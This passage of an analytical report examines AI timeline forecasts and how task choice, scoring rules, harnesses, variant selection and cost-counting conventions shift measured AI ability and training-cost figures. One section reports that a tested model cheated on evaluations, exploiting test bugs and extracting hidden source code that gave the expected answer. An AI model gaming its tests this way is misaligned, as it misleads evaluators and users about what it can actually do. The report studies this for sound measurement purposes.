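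Even the scaling law can be revised. Epoch tried to replicate the version published by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and found inconsistencies in the data. Correcting them brings the forecast date forward, without any change in opinions about spending or AI.

### If compute grows more slowly

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker connect growth in compute to growth in METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). They use this connection to examine how much a slowdown in spending would delay AI systems that can complete long tasks.

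They begin by multiplying training compute, C, by the quality of the algorithms, A. Doubling either has the same effect on the time horizon, Y. They assume that Y follows a power law, so that each doubling of A × C lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Their estimate of the exponent, which can be written γ (gamma), is about 0.45, so each doubling lengthens the horizon by roughly 37%. It follows that

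growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Next they need the growth of A. In their model it is proportional to

E^λ ÷ A^β

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, λ (lambda) measures how much additional experiments help, and β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find ideas as algorithms improve. If the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, algorithms improve faster, which makes the bottom grow faster too. The two eventually grow at the same rate, and from then on A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The researchers estimate that at recent rates of compute growth it takes only months to get halfway to this steady state.

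Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate, g. Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factors multiplying g are constant, so halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would then double every fourteen.

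The researchers based the size of the slowdown on OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028, then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate for 2029 to 2030. AI would then be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, with a 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate the delay is seven years, because AI can complete only shorter tasks at that rate and more of the growth has to take place after the slowdown begins.

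The researchers call this scenario primarily illustrative, and the evidence for the power law is limited. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so they would look proportional whatever caused the growth. The researchers therefore compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within a family use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The largest models showed some sign of levelling off. Allowing for this lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

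They also tested how much it matters that the model omits research labour. When they included researchers and assumed their number would keep growing as before, halving compute growth lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This check covers only human researchers, so the model still excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more hardware. Someone who expects such an acceleration in 2028 could reject the 2033 date without disputing any other number in the paper.

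Newer measurements also change the date projected without a slowdown. The 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 is 3.8 doublings short of a working month, or about 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028, even if the pace does not increase. The paper comes with a web app that converts any path of future compute into a path of time horizons, so readers can at least replace OpenAI's projection with their own.

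### The growth curve in AI 2027

The supplements to the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, include a timelines forecast by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimates when a "superhuman coder" will be developed, meaning an AI system that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizon into the future, starting from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and doubling about every 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which an AI system would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic a month and a half. The model also adds some months for the system to become cheap enough, then shortens the total time because AI tools speed up AI research.

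Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly 40% probability to "superexponential" growth, meaning growth faster than exponential. In their version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. These times form a geometric series, and even an infinite number of them adds up to only

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the start, whatever its initial value. The following table shows how many months it takes to reach different targets from different starting points, without allowing for faster AI research. A month of work means 167 hours.

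| Growth in the time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 | 29 |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 73 | 37 |
| From 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 | 45 |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's targets differ by a factor of 80. This changes the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The size of that reduction matters much more. With a 5% reduction, the total time for all doublings has a limit of 90 months, compared with 30 months for a 15% reduction. The original model fixed the reduction at 10%, with no uncertainty.

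In mid-2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that much of what readers would attribute to data came from the choice of curve. Someone else had already run the published simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035. So the superexponential assumption determines the early part of the forecast almost regardless of current ability. It also strongly influences the median, but the median still moves later when the simulations that use other curves take much longer.

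Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, the superexponential curve and a milder one that also speeds up over time. Each had three adjustable parameters. Eleven data points were too few to distinguish the curves, which fitted the past about equally well. But by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

Another criticism concerns the second method, which the forecasters preferred. It starts with the date at which AI systems will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, guessed that it would level off at 2.0, and looked for the date at which it would reach 1.5. They reported that moving the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But every ceiling in that range is above 1.5, so their sensitivity analysis covered only values unlikely to change the answer.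 With a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach the target. The simulation also used each forecaster's own estimate of the date instead of the fitted one.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group that produced *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, replied that several criticisms were correct and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the model, and withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They still thought such growth plausible because, for example, going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They wrote that anyone confident that growth has no such built-in acceleration should think superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, but still more than 10% likely if they accept the rest of the model.

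They also defended using judgement where data is lacking. They argued that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it makes a forecast worse, and that even a flawed public model gives critics something to improve. Titotal argued that extra parameters need supporting evidence, because with so little data a modeller can produce almost any date. Both arguments have some merit. Leaving out a factor means assuming its effect is zero, but the AI 2027 model was complicated enough that even careful readers could mistake the forecasters' judgement for a result of the data.

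Lifland had meanwhile revised the model to make the 10% reduction uncertain and to allow superexponential growth to begin later. The median date for the superhuman coder became 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, roughly two years later than before. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still about 25% to 40%.

### New data and changed requirements

By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. They think the three-year difference matters little in practice to governments, compared with the much larger shift from earlier forecasts of 2050 or later. That may be right for long-term planning, but three years is a long time for a company deciding when to build a data centre.

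The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update used new measurements to revise the current time horizon and the estimate of how fast it is growing. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for the model's target to count as reached, from three years of work to one. No benchmark result can establish that requirement, because it depends on a judgement about how well performance on test tasks carries over to real work, where instructions are often vague and nobody has written the tests in advance.

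A simple calculation shows how to separate the two effects. It assumes that the time horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles at a constant rate, and it leaves out AI systems that speed up research, which the AI Futures model includes. The table gives the number of months until the time horizon reaches the requirement.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
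| Three years of work | 63 | 40 |
| One year of work | 52 | 33 |

Changing both inputs, from the top left to the bottom right, makes the forecast date 30 months earlier. The lower requirement accounts for 11 of those months if the forecaster changes it first, and 7 if the forecaster changes the pace first. The rest comes from the new data on the pace. A published update should therefore include the intermediate result, which uses the new data and the old requirement. Otherwise, readers who see only the earlier date may mistake a change of judgement for new evidence.

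The April forecast is also conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. If a government restricted training, or a company paused it for safety reasons, the date could pass without showing that the forecast was wrong. Anyone estimating when the event will actually happen would also need to estimate the chance and length of such delays. The condition is reasonable for a study of what technology permits, but it excludes a whole class of reasons for a later date. A headline that omits it makes the event seem closer than the forecasters intended.

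### Sensitivity or selection

AI timeline models are sensitive to their inputs. The Direct Approach has given medians from 2029 to 2065 with the same basic equations. The superforecasters' inputs moved the date from Cotra's model about four decades later. Sarma and colleagues report that applying newer trends to compute-based models moves their central estimates from 2040 to around 2030. A forecaster who wanted an early or a late date could have found inputs that gave one.

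A rerun can't show whether forecasters chose their inputs to get a particular date, because it doesn't reveal which results they saw before choosing. The XPT inputs come closest to a blind test. The tournament closed in October 2022 and Epoch released its interactive model in May 2023, so the tournament's forecasters couldn't have chosen their answers to suit the model. Their inputs gave a much later date than Epoch's defaults, but that doesn't mean Epoch selected its inputs to get an early one. Epoch used research that was not available during the tournament, and its defaults extended past trends. The tournament's spending forecasts also proved too low, so inputs chosen without seeing the result can still be inaccurate.

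The strongest evidence of selection concerns AI 2027. Lifland wrote that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, but had probably done so implicitly to some extent. He thus admitted half-conscious selection, but not how large it was. Lifland later moved his medians back by about two years, and Kokotajlo moved his own estimate in the same direction, which does not suggest that they were determined to defend an early date. Lifland also wrote that the modelling had shifted his and Kokotajlo's expectations, which would be surprising if the model had only reflected what they already believed.

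People who rerun models also choose their inputs. Titotal drew six curves through or near METR's data, each with an argument for ignoring the data it didn't fit, and their dates for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never. He endorsed none of the curves and used them to show how much freedom a modeller has. A critic who published only the latest date would be as selective as a forecaster who published only the earliest. On this evidence, selection is plausible and in one case partly acknowledged, but its effect on published dates is unknown.

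Sarma and colleagues want independent bodies to test such models systematically. They note that nobody has done this for Cotra's model or for Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which also accounts for AI systems speeding up AI research. They propose that outside teams replicate these models, look for coding errors, and find out which parameters change the forecast dates most. "Red teams" would construct scenarios in which the predictions fail. Several institutions in universities, government and civil society should do this work, and they should be independent of the companies whose future they are forecasting.

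The dispute over AI 2027 supports the proposal. A physicist working in his spare time found problems that the model's builders then corrected, but nobody had assigned him the job, and he examined only the timelines forecast. Independent replication would not settle which value of a disputed input is correct, because a second team could reproduce the code without having a better estimate of the compute that transformative AI needs. Sarma and colleagues also ask for rival models with different structures, which could expose assumptions built into the equations, such as the exclusion of a software-only acceleration.

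They also propose a common record of the parameter choices in the leading models. Compiling it would take much less work than building a new model, and would let readers see where forecasts differ before anyone argues about the dates. To help detect selection, the record would need to keep old values as well as current ones, with the date of each change, the reason for it, and the forecast immediately before and after.

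## How test conditions change the measured ability of the same AI system

Several timeline models start from a test score. The simpler method in *AI 2027*, for example, extrapolated from a time horizon of 15 minutes, so every convention used to measure that horizon became an assumption of the forecast. Testers decide which tasks to include, how to turn passes and failures into one number, what to do when an AI system cheats, and how much money and software to give it. Comparing different results for the same system gives some idea of how much each decision matters.

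### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the length of each task. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

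METR fits a curve to each model's results. It is equivalent to

p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

where p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human time t. The fit chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β (beta), determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives

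80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. If β were 1, the same h would give an 80% horizon of about three hours.

The whole curve is set by two numbers, h and β, so results on very easy tasks affect the estimate for very hard ones. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts. Language models fail trivial tasks more often than that, and these failures make the fitted curve flatter. With a β of 0.6, the expected failure rate on one-minute tasks is about one in 50. A flatter curve tends to lower the 80% horizon. For the strongest models it also raises the 50% horizon, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures would lower the estimate.

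METR demonstrated this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

### One model's results, analysed several ways

METR published the pretend results in March 2026 as part of a reanalysis, after it found a mistake in its own method. It had fitted its curves with regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, in this case steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

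METR then tried other choices that seemed about as reasonable. The table shows some of the results for Opus 4.6. The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages that METR published.

| Analysis of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, after the fix | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
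| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The second row comes from a comparison of about ten curves, whose estimates differed by a factor of roughly 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. METR also checked how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The shared-slope curve did best, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure, but several others, including the standard curve, did similarly well.

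The correction in the third row adjusts for errors in the human times. METR calculates that about 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those with overestimated lengths, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, found that the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to a data set with no error. The method is speculative, and METR cannot rule out any effect between zero and a 60% reduction in the horizon.

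Developers could in principle train on the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Leaving these tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10% but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks, all of them public. On one of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

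METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. It estimates the effect of task choice by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from its own suite, and the resulting 95% interval often extends a factor of two in each direction. Results from alternative analyses mostly fall within that interval. However, the interval covers only the kinds of task that METR already uses. One of the researchers behind the original method, writing for METR, reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

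Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% horizons. So under the alternatives, a forecast that starts from a 50% horizon would usually begin lower, while one that starts from an 80% horizon, as *AI 2027* did, would often begin higher. A forecaster could pick whichever combination made the forecast look cautious.

The effect on a forecast date is fairly modest. A drop from 11 hours 59 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes is about 1.2 doublings, or three to eight months at the doubling times METR has published.

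### When the model cheats

Scoring rules can affect measured ability far more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test, or using a method the task forbids, as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

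| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest time horizon is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. That is 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 89 days, and two and a half years if they double every 196 days.

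METR does not consider any of the three values robust, and each rule has a weakness. If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for tasks it could have completed honestly. If it counts as success, the test partly measures how good the model is at finding flaws in tests. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, is probably the best basis for forecasting useful work, since an employer whose task has been faked still needs somebody to do it. But it makes measured ability depend on how inclined the model is to cheat, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect that inclination. A clearer instruction could therefore lengthen a model's time horizon without changing what the model can do.

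METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a forecaster who treats 11.3 hours as new evidence for the trend would be partly reasoning in a circle.

Publishing all three values at least lets readers see the effect of the rule. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

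### Which years the trend covers

The growth rate matters even more than the starting point when a forecast extends several years. METR (2026) published doubling times in January for three periods, all ending with the same recent models. The table projects two of the starting values for Opus 4.6 forward two years at each doubling time.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | From 11 h 59 min | From 7 h 11 min |
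|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 158 hours | 94 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 574 hours | 344 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 3,630 hours | 2,170 hours |

The results in the first column range from just under one month of work to almost two years, at 167 working hours a month. The choice of period changes the forecast by a factor of 23, and removing the public tasks changes it by a factor of 1.7. All three doubling times come from the same organisation and method, so a forecaster could accurately cite METR for any of these results.

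Fitting the trend over a long period includes more models but means assuming a constant rate of progress since 2019. A short period can reveal a recent acceleration but includes fewer models. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure, though it gives one of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. The seven-month trend greatly underestimated progress between 2024 and 2026, which is a reason to prefer shorter periods for near-term forecasts but doesn't show that the faster rate will last.

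Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from the tests. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's previous suite, compared with 89 on the new one. At the 109-day rate, 12 hours would grow to about 1,250 in two years. When METR revised the suite, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR considers the new suite better overall, but says it probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

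The new suite has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only five of them. If its staff have systematically overestimated how much time the long tasks take, recent models will look too capable and progress will look too fast. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised this possibility about the acceleration in 2025. METR also calculated these doubling times before the March fix, which lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, so the corrected doubling times would probably be a little longer.

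### What a larger budget buys

A time horizon doesn't include the cost of running the model. METR limits the tokens and time in each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. This is a sensible way to find the limits of a model's ability, but it is less useful for estimating what a fixed sum of money will buy.

Epoch AI sets a fixed budget as part of its newest mathematics test. The test has 68 conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave every model one attempt at each problem, with the same budget of up to $300 and 72 hours per problem.

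In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

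The three extra solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 per successful attempt, all above the $300 limit, so repeating the official run many times might not have found them. The other two problems were much easier for Astra, which solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four. It failed all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. The larger budget therefore seems to have helped with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability and made no difference to most of the others. Because Epoch changed the agent software as well as the budget, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budget alone.

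Epoch AI does not count the additional solutions towards Astra's score, which remains 3% instead of 7%. It lists them separately because mathematicians are interested in any solution to these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, also lists solutions from elsewhere, many of them from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. A forecaster could cite 3%, 7% or 25% as the current state of the art, though the 25% includes the work of other systems and perhaps of people who used no AI.

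Counting any success across several attempts also raises scores, even when the budget per attempt stays the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but solved partly different problems each time. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives 17%. That figure is useful for a user who can easily check answers, as Lean allows, but 13% is closer to what a user would get when nobody can tell which of two answers is right.

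### One harness or two

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals a player has to work out without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 with two harnesses and six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The foundation published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

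| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the history of long conversations. Astra scored higher with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, at a slightly lower cost.

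These runs nearly isolate the effect of reasoning effort, since the model and harness stay the same within each column. With the Standard harness, the score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although the model scores higher with reasoning off than at low effort. More effort doesn't necessarily mean a bigger budget, as maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both columns, presumably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may explain some of the irregularities. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, which is hard to reconcile with any of the costs in the table.

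OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers get in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI has a clear interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found that the same two features had a large effect.

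The argument for one standard harness is that differences in scores then come from the models. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface. A harness can contain a good deal of human ingenuity. In an earlier test with Duke University, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a strong argument against harnesses built for a particular game, but a much weaker one against general features for managing long conversations, which a customer can use for any task.

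A standard harness can also distort comparisons between models, because some models depend more than others on the features it leaves out. OpenAI's settings nearly tripled Sol's score, while the Provider Adapter multiplied Astra's best score by only 1.6, partly because no score can exceed 100%. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of games. If newer models depend less on the missing features, a trend based on the standard harness will show faster growth than users experience.

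METR instead chooses a suitable harness for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. This reduces the risk of understating a model's ability but leaves more to the tester's judgement. Changes in infrastructure have had a smaller effect on METR's results than on ARC Prize's. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software, the time horizon of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270. Random variation between runs probably accounts for some of these changes.

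A forecast of what customers will be able to do should start from the best harness available to them, while a comparison between developers needs a common one. ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both kinds of harness, which makes its Standard harness a kind of reference case. Press reports sometimes omit the labels. Many contrasted Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The news site TNW made the same comparison, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

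### Choosing the best of many variants

The tests described so far show how much room there is for selection, but not that anyone chose a test condition because it gave a better score. The best-documented case of developers choosing among results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. An AI system rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

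*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that developers could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The researchers argued that this practice inflates ratings and that a few large companies had benefited most. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

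LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a rating. That figure came from a simulation that drew ratings from a normal distribution, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the distribution's spread arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, choosing the best of 50 identical models after 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in.

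A calculation supports the operators on this point. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such ratings is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points with that many votes, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters really like them.

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the leaderboard's operators argue that choosing a variant that really is better is not a bias, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. That is right if the leaderboard measures what the reader cares about. But a developer that makes many variants and keeps the one voters like best may be selecting for a style that wins votes. Fresh votes won't remove that advantage, because the new voters have similar tastes.

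The evidence that developers can tailor models to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard is indirect. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still suggests that familiarity with the kind of question people ask on the site can improve a score considerably.

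The operators also said that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought this missed the most interesting point. A company can still test dozens of variants, use the scores to choose which one to release, and leave the other scores unpublished. That gives the company a reason to aim for high leaderboard scores, and it keeps everyone else from knowing how well its models usually do.

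A constant bias of this kind would raise every point on a forecaster's trend line without changing its slope. But the slope becomes too steep if developers test more variants each year or get better at predicting what voters like.

Singh and colleagues proposed that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the operators planned instead to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. New votes help correct scores inflated by luck, which was already a small problem by the operators' own figures. Only Singh and colleagues' proposal would show readers how many variants a developer had tested before choosing which to release.

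## How counting rules change compute and cost figures

Cost figures, like test scores, depend on counting conventions. A report can truthfully put the cost of the same training run at $5 million or $50 million, depending on whether it counts the rent on the chips or the price of buying them. Forecasters use such figures as starting points and so carry the convention into their forecasts, often without stating it.

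### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours (one chip working for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, so

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that its published training cost covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Many people still compared this figure with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

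*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) sets out the main ways to calculate a model's cost. One method multiplies chip hours by a rental price, as DeepSeek did. Another adds the cost of electricity to the share of the hardware's value that the training run uses up (the amortised cost). The paper also estimates the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, with experiments and staff included. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of that total, and energy only 2–6%.

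These methods give very different figures for V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the price of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, and assumes that hardware loses 36% of its value each year. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about 57 days, during which the chips would have lost nearly 7% of their value. Electricity adds about $0.4 million if each chip and its share of the equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The full-development figure is based on the assumptions that experiments used as much computing as the final run and that staff accounted for the same share of the cost as Cottier and colleagues found elsewhere.

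| What the figure counts | Cost of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Rent for the final run | $5.6 million |
| Lost value of the chips, plus electricity | $4–7 million |
| Rent for the final run and experiments, plus staff | $16–22 million |
| Buying the chips | $49–98 million |

Only the first figure is DeepSeek's. The third is the least certain, because DeepSeek didn't disclose how much it spent on experiments or staff. The amortised cost also assumes that the chips have other work after the run ends. If they stand idle half the time, each run's share of their cost roughly doubles.

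The $5.6 million figure is useful to a company that wants to repeat a known training recipe on rented chips. It is much less useful for estimating what a new competitor would need, because the competitor would also have to develop the recipe.

### From a cost to a forecast

The gap between purchase price and amortised cost is just as wide for larger runs. Epoch estimates that xAI's first Colossus cluster, which trained Grok-3, cost about $4 billion. At the same rate of depreciation, a 100-day run would use up about $460 million of the cluster's value.

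If a forecaster assumes that spending triples every year, roughly the historical trend according to Epoch, the date of the first $100 billion training run depends on which cost they start from. Counting from February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the date is early 2028 using the cluster's $4 billion price and early 2030 using the amortised cost of $460 million. The two costs may also grow at different rates, because longer runs raise the amortised cost without changing the price of the cluster. In Epoch's median projection, the largest runs get about 13% longer each year at first.

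Mixing conventions causes larger errors than using either one consistently. The FLOP-per-dollar figure in Epoch's Direct Approach model covers a chip's whole working life, so it should be multiplied by amortised spending. At Epoch's 2023 value of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, amortised spending of $460 million gives 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the run, which fits Epoch's estimate that Grok-3 used more than 10²⁶. Using $4 billion instead gives 1.6 × 10²⁷, almost nine times as much.

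Newer figures often describe companies instead of models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure is useful for forecasting Anthropic's demand for chips, but it would be far too high as the cost of a model, because a company also pays for experiments and for serving its customers.

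### Price per token and price per score

The cost of using a model depends on the unit. Developers sell tokens, while customers mostly want correct answers or finished work.

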